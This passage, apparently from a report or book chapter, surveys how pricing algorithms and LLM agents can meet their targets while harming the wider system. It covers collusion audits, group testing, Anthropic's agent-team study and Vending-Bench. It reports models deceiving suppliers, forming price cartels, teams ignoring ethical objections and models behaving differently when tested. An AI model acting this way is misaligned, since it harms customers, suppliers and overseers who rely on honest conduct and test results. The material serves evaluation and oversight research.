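Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turned this idea into an audit that needs neither the algorithm's code nor the rivals' records:

1. In every round, the seller's algorithm logs the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it actually posted, and the quantity it sold.
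2. The auditor estimates sales at each price by dividing the recorded sales by the probability of that price. If a price had a 10% chance and sold 3 units, it counts as 30 for that round, and every other price counts as zero. Over many rounds, these estimates are right on average.
3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the missed profit.
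4. If the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, they repeat step 3 for every plausible cost and keep the lowest regret.
5. The seller passes if the average regret per round, plus a margin of error, is no more than twice a target set in advance.

The test is stricter if it looks for a separate replacement for each price the seller charged. In an example from the paper, one seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes a weaker test that compares its profit with what the best single price would have earned. It fails the stricter test because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, proved that the weaker test can also miss high prices when neither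 seller has such inside knowledge.

The original audit works only if the algorithm tries every price at least occasionally, including ones no sensible seller would want. The refined version lets sellers leave prices out, but assumes the highest regret consistent with the data.

The amount of data the test needs is still a serious problem. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the least likely always has a 1% chance, and the target is 5% of the highest price. Using the 2024 paper's margin of error at 95% confidence, a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about 1.7 billion rounds to pass. That margin is a worst-case figure, and Hartline and colleagues list tests that need less data as future work.

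The audit's other weakness is that the auditor doesn't know the sellers' true costs. In the two-seller market, the true cost is 1. If the auditor accepts 1.53 as a plausible cost, both sellers pass while charging the monopoly price of 1.92, because at that cost 1.92 is the most profitable reply to a rival charging the same. The 2025 paper found the same problem with Q-learning programs, which failed the audit when the range of plausible costs was narrow and accurate but passed when it extended far above the true cost. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market.

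Failing the test doesn't prove collusion, either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test flags both algorithms that learn to collude and those that make statistical mistakes.

#### Asking the algorithm what it would do

An auditor who can run the algorithms may not need to know the costs. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) freeze two pricing programs and work out what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. They then draw an arrow from each pair to the pair the programs would charge next.

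With three possible prices, there are nine pairs. In a competitive example, all nine lead straight to the low price. In a collusive one, most lead to a price war before returning to the high price. The auditor therefore looks for long paths, a pair of prices that many paths pass through, and few pairs that lead directly to the usual price.

In 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs with fifteen prices, the correlations between these three features and the programs' profits had absolute values between 0.57 and 0.67. That is strong enough for choosing which programs to examine further, but not for convicting anyone. The method also misses sellers who would respond to a price cut with a permanent price war, because none of the paths lead back to the high price. It would be hard to apply to a language model that keeps written notes, since nobody could list all its possible situations.

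#### Price screens

A price screen compares actual prices with an estimate of the competitive price. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, use a market that makes the calculation easy. Each of two firms has a cost of 2 per unit and sells

1,400 − 200 × (its own price) + 100 × (its rival's price)

units. The competitive price is 6 and a cartel would charge 8, so a price of 7 looks like collusion that is half successful.

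But 7 is also the competitive price if the cost has risen from 2 to 3.5, or if demand has grown enough to raise the first number in the formula from 1,400 to 1,700. A screen that uses last year's costs or demand will flag either change as collusion. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) warns that collusive prices can closely resemble competitive ones, especially in markets that change quickly.

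Even with an accurate benchmark, an evaluator can't tell why prices are high. As the title of *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) indicates, sellers can charge supracompetitive prices because their software uses a wrong model of demand. The evaluator can establish a divergence without knowing the reason, but needs to know whether prices would have been lower without the software.

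Ordinary-looking prices don't rule out a divergence either. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller receives 0.67 on average if the bids are independent, but only 0.50 if they are always equal. Each bidder's record looks the same in both cases, so a screen that checks one bidder at a time can't detect the difference. The paper argues that regret audits may miss it too.

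### Warning signs and false alarms

A full audit is expensive, so an evaluator needs cheaper signs that show where to look.

**Falling diversity of choices.** In the simulations of Italian cities, drivers used fewer roads as adoption rose. Having several providers may not prevent this, because Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes recommended by different navigation services overlapped by 68 to 97%. Less diversity isn't harmful in itself, though. Drivers may be using fewer roads because those roads are better.

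**Rising correlation between agents.** Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each with three prompts. After removing what the known features of each auction could explain, they found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of agents using the same model and almost none between those of agents using different models.

An alarm set to detect 0.053 would go off constantly in a real market. Xu and colleagues also examined 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The bidders were already so correlated that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on the assumptions. More data doesn't lower the threshold. Part of the difficulty is that operators can lawfully bid under several names, and 40 names in the data belonged to 23 operators. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count a market's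 independent decision-makers instead of trying to catch conspirators.

The two sellers of the book about flies would have been easy to catch because their prices stayed in a fixed ratio. However, two shops that buy from the same wholesaler and add fixed percentages will also keep a fixed ratio. The cases differ in timing, since the shops' prices move when the wholesaler's price does, whereas the booksellers' prices kept rising although their costs had not changed.

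Local gains that shrink as adoption grows can be a sign of divergence. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) gives an example in which travel times on different routes become equal once about 17% of drivers use an app, so the app can no longer save anyone time by suggesting another route. This sign is ambiguous because the gap between users and non-users also closes if the app has made everyone's trip faster, so the evaluator has to check whether the average trip became longer or shorter.

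#### Shared shocks and ordinary growth

Most false alarms come from events that affect everyone. A rise in the oil price raises all petrol prices, and a new suburb adds traffic to every nearby road. The evaluator can subtract the effect of known causes such as fuel costs, weather and population, then look at what remains. Comparing the results with similar places that don't use the optimiser helps account for causes nobody thought of. If traffic grew by 5% both in a city with an app and in one where hardly anyone uses it, the app is an unlikely explanation.

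If divergence is rare, most warnings from even a good alarm will be false. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 markets, 20 of which have a real divergence. An alarm that detects 80% of real cases and goes off in 5% of the others will produce 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones. About three quarters of the warnings are false, so a warning justifies a closer investigation but not a penalty. Requiring two signs instead of one reduces the number of false alarms, provided the same shock doesn't cause both.

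### The methods compared

| Method | Data needed | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Outage times and frequent measurements of the system | Short-run effect of removing the optimiser | Slow responses, and users who switch to another tool |
| Staggered adoption | Outcomes in whole markets before and after adoption | Effect on markets that adopted | Other changes that occurred at the same time |
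| Inferred adoption dates | Detailed records of behaviour | Probable adopters and dates | Adopters whose behaviour shows no clear break |
| Price of anarchy | Traffic flows and road capacities, or individual trips | Distance from the best possible pattern | Whether the optimiser caused the distance |
| Decomposition | Amount of each activity and its use per unit | Contributions of scale, mix and efficiency | What would have happened otherwise |
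| Regret test | Logged price probabilities, prices and sales, and a range of costs | Profitable prices the seller passed up | High prices that an inflated cost would justify |
| Querying frozen algorithms | Ability to run the algorithms | Price wars that follow a cut | Permanent price wars and very complex agents |
| Price screen | Prices, costs and an estimate of demand | Prices above the competitive level | The reason for them, and coordination at ordinary prices |
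| Warning signs | Routine monitoring data | Where to investigate | Cause and size of any harm |

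## Testing AI agents in groups before release

The methods in the last section work only once an optimiser is in use, but a developer of AI agents can look for problems earlier by running many copies of an agent in a simulator. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case where such a test might have helped. Crawlers competing to collect training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down.

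### Why one agent's score is not enough

In one of the games that Willis and colleagues use, agents fish in a shared lake. Suppose there are four agents and the lake holds 100 tons of fish. In each of 20 rounds, an agent fishes either with restraint, taking an eighth of the stock, or intensively, taking a quarter. If *R* tons are left, the stock in the next round is *R* + 2*R*(1 − *R* ÷ 100). If all four agents show restraint, 50 tons are left and the lake refills completely, but if all four fish intensively, they empty it in the first round and catch nothing in the other 19.

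The table gives the catch in tons over the whole game, if each agent sticks to one way of fishing.

| Agents fishing intensively | Each intensive agent | Each restrained agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 288 | 144 | 721 |
| 2 | 78 | 39 | 234 |
| 3 | 39 | 19 | 135 |
| 4 | 25 | – | 100 |

An evaluator who tested one intensive agent among three restrained ones would find that it caught 15% more than a restrained agent would have in its place. If all four users then installed the intensive agent, each would catch 25 tons. No user could fix this alone, because one who went back to restraint would catch only 19 tons.

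Comparing users with non-users in the same run is misleading here too. Intensive agents catch twice as much as the others in every row, but the second agent to fish intensively reduces its own catch from 144 tons to 78. The evaluator therefore has to check what each user would get by switching.

A good result in a small group may not hold in a large one. Willis and colleagues asked three language models to write strategies for the game, some favouring the group and others favouring themselves. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix. In groups of 64, even its group-favouring strategies produced a total catch only about halfway between the worst possible and the best.

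Using more capable models does not reliably solve the problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable models can be less cooperative, even when an agent loses nothing by helping. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two leading models did better than the Nash equilibrium in almost all the two-player games, but nearly every model scored far below it in another part of the test suite.

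### A test procedure

1. Fix the model version, instructions, tools, memory and how often the agent acts. Changing any of these can change the result, as the pricing experiments showed.
2. Choose the system outcome, and decide what participants would use if they didn't have the agent.
3. Run the system with no copies of the agent, then with one, then with several, and finally with a copy for every participant.
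4. At each adoption rate, record the local target for users and non-users, and the system outcome. Then rerun the system with one user switched to the alternative, to see whether that user does better or worse.
5. Repeat the runs with other companies' models among the participants, and then with people.
6. Find the lowest adoption rate at which the system outcome is worse than with no copies, although each user still does better with the agent than without it.

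In the fishing game, that rate is one agent in four. The harm doesn't always grow steadily as the rate rises from there, so the evaluator needs to test several intermediate rates. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves that a model's larger market share can help or hurt the people it advises, depending on the game. In one of its examples, the model with a medium share does best.

The agents in a run all affect one another, so a run with 1,000 agents is a single observation, just as a whole town was in the job-coaching example. To make runs easier to repeat, Willis and colleagues asked each model to write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into code, which could play thousands of games without further calls to the model. This let them test groups of up to 256 agents and repeat each mix 200 times. Developers can also read a strategy before anyone uses it. But a live agent might change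 its approach in a situation the strategy doesn't cover, which the code can't do.

The test should also vary the conditions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether agents respond to the size of a shared risk and to what their partners do, or behave the same way everywhere. An agent that does not adapt may look cooperative in one setting only because its usual behaviour happens to suit that setting.

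#### Where the target and the outcome part

Willis and colleagues ran nearly the whole procedure in a public goods game. Each player can keep one point or contribute it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. In a group of 64, a player who contributes a point gets back about 0.03 points, while the other 63 gain almost 2 points in total.

With strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, welfare collapsed when only about 40% of the players were told to favour the group. A developer who tested those models with a selfish minority would have seen little wrong. Welfare held up much better with Gemini's strategies, because even the selfish ones often contributed.

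Adoption rates also change as people copy what works. To model this, Willis and colleagues let 512 simulated users imitate others whose agents earned more. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions, depending on the game. Welfare fell to 4% of the possible range in the public goods game and 15% in the fishing game. In a third game, where half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, it was 23%, about what a group scores if nobody contributes.

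In groups of four, the corresponding figures were 65, 91 and 57%. Small groups did better partly because some contained only cooperative agents, which earned a lot, and other users then copied the choice of agent. The simulated users had no brand loyalty and paid nothing to switch, and the results depended on how strongly they responded to earnings. The finding that larger groups are at greater risk is therefore more useful than the percentages.

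### Anthropic's study of agent teams

Companies also use agents in teams that share a goal. Shen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a team follows its developer's *specification* as well as a single agent does. A specification is a written account of how a developer wants its AI system to behave. For the Claude models, the researchers used Anthropic's published constitution as the specification.

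They wrote 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with the specification. Ten were consulting jobs based on misconduct that American federal agencies had punished. In one, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and noted that its most profitable customers were often poor or from minorities. The other two were programming tasks. One involved a news recommender, for which false articles tended to attract more views. The other involved a policy for treating possible sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

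In the consulting jobs, agents with different roles emailed one another and one of them wrote the final proposal. A single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and was told to imagine the discussion. Seven AI models from several companies graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for how well it followed the specification. The programming tasks needed no grader, because the researchers could run the code and count the views, costs, false articles and missed cases.

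With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on average than single agents on business goals and lower on adherence. In the consulting jobs, the adherence gap was 2.92 points. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal usually earned top marks for adherence, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all the refusals. For the loan request, a single agent refused and offered a plan for responsible lending, scoring 7 for adherence and 2 for business. A team proposed finding customers in poor postcodes and keeping records for a legal defence, scoring 2.5 for adherence and 5.5 for business.

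#### Suspected causes

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two main causes. The first was the division of labour. An agent whose only job was to forecast revenue rarely considered who would pay it, but agents with broader roles did raise concerns.

The second was that those concerns often had no effect. Agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. Others tried to be helpful by adding a caveat to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it.

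In one run of the news task, a team promised in its documentation to limit misinformation, but its code ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. False articles made up 88% of the team's top 50, compared with 20% for the single agent in the matching run. This may have been an ordinary programming error, and so a failure of coordination more than of ethics, but readers would have received the same false articles either way.

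Testers can't tell from transcripts how much each cause contributed. They would have to change one cause at a time, for example by giving every agent the full task while keeping the same team.

#### The human check

An AI grader might score a proposal as more ethical just because its language is cautious. To check this, the researchers asked people recruited online to rate 74 of the consulting proposals by what would happen if a company followed them. The raters didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42.

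The human ratings make it unlikely that the gap comes only from the graders' preference for certain wording. The human ratings are less reliable for individual proposals, since only one person rated each, and they correlated moderately with the AI scores (0.57).

#### Fixes and newer models

Fixes based on review did not close the gap. The programming teams already required one agent to approve another's work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and accept the result. One agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation after it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

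Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, offers a possible explanation. In his simulations, rules and roles helped a group when they fixed how its members built up shared information, but lost their advantage when the signals were uninformative or impossible to check. Approval from a reviewer who hasn't examined the goal is one such signal.

Across 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, changing who reported to whom didn't help much either. Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, made more difference. The table shows how far teams fell below single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

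| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, both single agents and teams behaved better with the newer model, but the gap between them stayed the same. A developer who tested only on the other two tasks might have thought the problem was solved.

The study also covered three other models. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini did not. Their smaller gaps don't necessarily mean they behaved better, because GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams struggled to send correctly formatted emails. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic cases, and their evidence supports this. They chose tasks that would bring out the conflict, so the average gap is weak evidence about ordinary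 office work.

The study measures how well cooperating teams follow a specification, which is related to but different from harm to outsiders. If the bank followed the team's plan, its customers would suffer, so a low score is a useful warning. But nobody carried out the plans, and the researchers did not vary how many banks used such teams. A team of agents could also follow its specification perfectly while sending too many cars down one road.

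### Simulated markets and shared resources

#### Vending machines

Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, gives an AI model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and asks it to make as much money as possible in a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these average final balances:

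| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models earned less when they competed, but competition may have lowered prices for customers, so the drop in earnings isn't in itself a sign of harm. The models did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. In a ranking by bank balance, the money gained this way counts as success.

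Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than previous models and earned less. A few weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model in its Arena games to start price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 of its truces.

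Those broken truces show why the evaluator should record the prices customers pay. Breaking a promise to a fellow cartel member is dishonest, but it benefits customers if it brings prices down. The changes from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 also took only about four months, so a result for one version is a poor guide to how the next will behave.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft with Arizona State University, in which one agent acts for the customer and another for the business. InfoQ covered it under the headline *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025). If a seller can manipulate a customer's agent, that agent has failed its own user, so this is not a case of an agent meeting its target while the wider system gets worse. Still, agents that behave well among honest copies of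 themselves may do badly among sellers trying to exploit them, so the procedure's mixed runs should include some hostile participants.

#### Fishing and charging

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is a more elaborate version of the fishing game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes monthly rounds in which the agents choose their catches at the same time and then talk freely. A run lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the fish run out. Each agent gains by catching more, but the group's survival depends on the total catch.

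*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going in the original tests, mostly because the others reasoned poorly about long-term consequences. Many of those collapses are therefore malfunctions, since an agent that doesn't foresee the fish running out also ruins its own catch.

Newer models still have trouble. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested models in a variant of GovSim. In one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest efficiency of eight models, at 62%, and lasted an average of 10.8 rounds, while Qwen 3.5 Flash had an efficiency of 19% and lasted 2.8 rounds. The survival rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five runs per model. Five runs would be enough to separate the best model from the worst, but not to rank the models in between.

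Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that share a few slots, such as places at a charging station. In each round, an agent either tries to get a slot or holds back. If demand fits capacity, those who tried gain a point and the others lose one. Otherwise, the scores reverse. Johnson found that diverse, learning agents overloaded the system more often than simple ones when there were slots for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when there were more slots.

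With only one slot, his most sophisticated group overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, while some of its members won 84.2% of the time. An agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back, so the winners were mostly agents that did so, and their success didn't cause the overload.

The simple agents also had an advantage because each tried for a slot with a probability equal to the number of slots divided by the number of agents, information the other agents didn't have. Seven such agents would overload a single slot only about 26% of the time. The experiment is still a good reason to test agents with both scarce and plentiful resources, but it doesn't show that a city should prefer cheap software in its cars.

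### How far to trust the results

Language models often play the customers or neighbours in these tests. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that such agents can match the overall level of human cooperation without matching how individuals behave. An evaluator wants to know how people would respond to a new agent, and a simulation with the right average may still get that wrong. Runs with real people are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for the adoption rates where the simulated results change most.

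**Simulated markets.** In December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but sold nothing. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, tops the rankings in Andon Labs' simulated *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515. The comparison isn't fair, because a new business has much less to work with after three days than a vending machine has after a year, but it is a good reason not to treat a simulated balance as a forecast.

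Adding a single sentence to the prompt changed prices in the GPT-4 experiments. Willis and colleagues reduced this sensitivity to wording by using four different words for each attitude, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". A developer should likewise test varied wordings of the instructions users are likely to write, including careless ones.

An AI grader may favour certain phrases or miss the same problems as the model it grades. It is safer to measure prices, waiting times or missed diagnoses directly, and to have people check a sample of whatever needs judgement.

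**Agents that recognise a test.** *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can behave differently when they are being tested, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. Testing could also make an agent look worse than it is, since an agent that takes a simulated market for a game may be more ruthless than it would be with real customers. Realistic records and ordinary-looking tasks help disguise a test, but a developer can't be sure they have worked.

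The mechanisms found in a group test are more likely to carry over to deployment than the measurements. Heavy use will deplete a real shared resource too, and a team of real agents can leave an objection out of the next email. The adoption rate at which harm begins, the size of a cartel's profit and the ranking of models depend much more on the details of the simulation. If a group test finds harm, the developer has good reason to delay release or limit the number of users until it understands the cause. The developer still has to monitor the agents after release even if the test finds no harm.

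### What to monitor after release

The developer should first track the adoption rate, including other companies' products built on the same model. If harm began at 40% adoption in the simulator, the developer should pause the rollout well before real adoption reaches that level and compare real outcomes with the simulated ones. During the pause, it can also run one of the experiments described earlier, while some places still don't have the agent.

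Monitoring also has to cover people who never chose to use the agent. The vending-machine operator would need to track unpaid bills to suppliers and refunds refused to customers, as well as its own balance. If the agents share something limited, such as charging points, the developer should watch the ratio of capacity to users, because it can fall even when the software hasn't changed. The developer should also repeat the group tests whenever the model version or the instructions change.

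Messages between agents are harder to monitor. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company's network of real vending machines was small enough for staff to check almost every customer conversation. Staff could not keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another, so Andon Labs used other AI agents to monitor these. Those overseers may miss things for the same reasons as AI graders, so people should still read a random sample of the messages, including some that the overseers did not flag.

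## Deciding whether the optimiser succeeded

Suppose monitoring confirms that an agent did what its user asked but also made the wider system worse. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether the agent succeeded, and they usually argue over the word *aligned*. Some apply it to any system that does what it was built to do, others apply it only to a system that treats everyone fairly, and a third group thinks it makes little sense to apply it to a single agent.

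### A target fixed in advance

Großmann's case for judging an AI system only against a target fixed in advance has four steps:

1. A system is misaligned only if it departs from some target, such as its user's intentions.
2. Nobody can observe intentions directly. If we work them out after seeing the result, we can call almost any harm unintended.
3. A charge of misalignment that fits every bad outcome explains none of them, and no evidence could refute it.
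4. An evaluator must therefore fix the target first and judge the system against that.

He compares this with negligence law, in which courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time. In his example, an AI system in 2000 invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging by results would reclassify that system from aligned to misaligned long after it had finished its work.

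The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2018. He defined an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. A loyal assistant can misunderstand a request or fail to see a side effect and still be aligned. Christiano's test is harder to apply than Großmann's, because an evaluator can more easily check whether a system met a written target than determine what it was trying to do.

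By either standard, two rival pricing agents that raise their owners' profits are both aligned, even if their customers overpay for years. Both standards seem too easy to meet, since whoever sets the target can leave out everyone else's interests.

A fixed target can also protect outsiders, provided someone includes their interests before the results arrive. The comparison with negligence supports this. A court judges a driver by what the driver could have known, but it also expects the driver to look out for pedestrians, and getting to work on time is no defence. The fixed-target view is right that the standard should be set in advance, but it doesn't specify whose interests the standard should protect.

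### Fair treatment of everyone affected

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They consider a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. One of their examples is a system that favours its user but creates negative externalities for society, which describes many cases where an optimiser meets its target while the wider system gets worse. They also consider a system misaligned if it restricts its user too much for the sake of a collective goal.

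Their later paper, Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), gives the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems affect people who never gave them an instruction.
2. Someone has to be able to justify the system to those people, who don't all share the same values.
3. "It did what the user intended" doesn't justify it to them, and neither does a developer's own formula, such as "helpful, honest and harmless".
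4. Principles that come out of a fair process could justify it, so developers should align AI systems with those principles.

The word "disproportionately" matters because an assistant is allowed to take its user's side. If it helps someone write a better job application, another candidate may lose the job, and few people would call that unfair. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be loyal, but not too loyal. They warn that developers may put users ahead of everyone else when the harm is spread thinly, as when 6,000 drivers lose a minute each. They also doubt that adding up gains and losses is always the right way to settle such conflicts, because a larger gain for one person doesn't cancel another person's rights.

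Großmann replies that this only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People who disagree about traffic on their street will also disagree about who should sit on the committee. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a related worry, that people may never reach an agreement, is less acute than it seems, because people can influence which agreements are feasible and have good reason to negotiate to avoid at least the worst outcomes.

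That answer works better for catastrophes than for a minute's delay, which hardly anyone would bother to negotiate about. But societies have already settled many smaller questions. For example, long public argument produced competition law, which includes the principle that rivals should not fix prices together. An evaluator can apply that principle's purpose to two pricing programs now, although the statutes may not cover them. Where no settled principle exists, an evaluator who takes the fair-treatment view cannot reach a verdict until someone has run the process.

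Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* avoids much of this dispute by using two terms. *Direct alignment* is about whether a system achieves its operator's goals, and *social alignment* is about its effects on wider groups. An optimiser that meets its target while the wider system gets worse therefore succeeds at direct alignment but fails at social alignment. Social alignment generally requires outside intervention, because the operator may gain from leaving things as they are.

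### Judging the group instead of the agent

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* opens with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure as many seats as possible for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms treat the bookings as real demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has met its objective.

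The argument from such cases is this:

1. The effect of one agent's action depends on what the other agents do.
2. Agents that each follow their specification perfectly can therefore produce a result that none of their users wanted.
3. Inspecting the agents one at a time won't prevent this, because an inspector may find nothing wrong with any of them.
4. Developers should therefore try to align the whole group, along with the rules it works under.

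In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine AI agents arranging medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants to distribute it by need, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. An evaluator could approve all four agents and still not know who would get the medicine. Joe Edelman and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to institutions. They want AI systems and institutions aligned together, because an AI system can serve a company perfectly and still do harm if the company's goals conflict with what other people value.

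The evidence for the second premise is good. Anthropic's agent teams often did worse on ethics than single agents. Großmann also cites a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents' tendency to conform drove a population towards the opposite of each agent's default opinion. But he points out that none of these studies first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

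He also rejects the idea that aligning the group would be enough. A well-behaved group still has to deal with people, institutions and other groups, so the same problem returns one level up. Blaming the group can also mean blaming nobody, because no one owns a collection of rival agents. And the standard that Carichon and colleagues propose, *holistic alignment*, is so demanding that a routing app probably could not meet it. An agent must fit in with other agents' objectives, respect the full range of users' preferences and values, and ensure humanity's well-being.

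The best reply is that somebody can usually change the rules at each level. For example, a booking platform could make phantom bookings expensive by charging a deposit, without changing any of the three agents. Großmann himself wants the people who deploy agents to remain accountable for the effects. The group view is more useful for finding a remedy than for judging an agent.

### How much did one agent contribute?

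Whichever view an evaluator takes, they will be asked how much of the harm a particular agent caused. The answer depends on what they remove from the system for comparison. In the version of Braess's network where all 4,000 drivers use an app and cross the link, each driver needs 80 minutes, compared with 65 without the app. The table gives the total extra travel time the app causes across all drivers.

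| Comparison | Extra travel time | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One driver goes back to an old route | 35 minutes | Does this person's use of the app slow the city down? |
| Nobody has the app | 60,000 minutes | Has the app made the city worse? |
| Everyone switches to a rival app with the same directions | None | Would withdrawing this app help? |

In the first row, the app saves its user 5 minutes, because the old route would now take 85 minutes. But it puts one more car on a road that the other 3,999 drivers use. This delays each of them by 0.01 minutes, or about 40 minutes in total, so drivers as a group lose about 35 minutes.

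Multiplying 35 minutes by 4,000 drivers gives 140,000 minutes, more than twice the app's total effect, because 35 minutes is the effect of a driver who joins when the narrow roads are already full. The first driver to cross the link saved 25 minutes and delayed the others by only 20, which left the city slightly better off. If the shares of blame must add up to the total effect, an evaluator can average each driver's effect over every order in which the drivers could have joined. This average, called the *Shapley value*, is 15 minutes per driver here.

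A developer will probably prefer the last row. Its zero is the correct figure for deciding whether to withdraw one app while its rival stays available, but it is a poor excuse for the harm. The rival could give the same excuse, and then neither company would be responsible for the 60,000 minutes of delay their apps caused together.

#### The difference reward

Around 2000 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, turned the removal of one agent into a way of training it. Their *difference reward* is

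*D* = *G*(with the agent) − *G*(without the agent)

where *G* is the system outcome, written so that higher is better. For traffic, *G* can be the total travel time with a minus sign in front.

With all 4,000 drivers on the link, the total is 320,000 minutes. If one driver stays at home, the other 3,999 need 79.98 minutes each and the total falls to about 319,840, so that driver's difference reward is about −160. Half of this is the driver's own trip, and half is the delay the driver causes everyone else. The table compares that driver's two choices while the others stay on the link.

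| Route | Own trip | Delay to others | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the link | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | −160 |
| Old route | 85 minutes | 40 minutes | −125 |

An agent that learns from its own travel time will choose the link, but one that learns from the difference reward will choose the old route. *G* without the agent doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so a choice that raises *D* by 35 minutes also raises *G* by the same amount.

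Developers could train each agent on *G* directly, but the agent would learn slowly. A gain of 35 minutes is hard to notice in a total of 320,000 that changes every day for other reasons. Subtracting the value *G* would have without the agent cancels much of that noise. If every driver learned from this difference reward, they could settle with about 500 crossing the link, which gives the lowest total. The reward acts like the toll in Pigou's example because each driver's score includes the delay they cause everyone else, but nobody pays money.

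#### Where it fails

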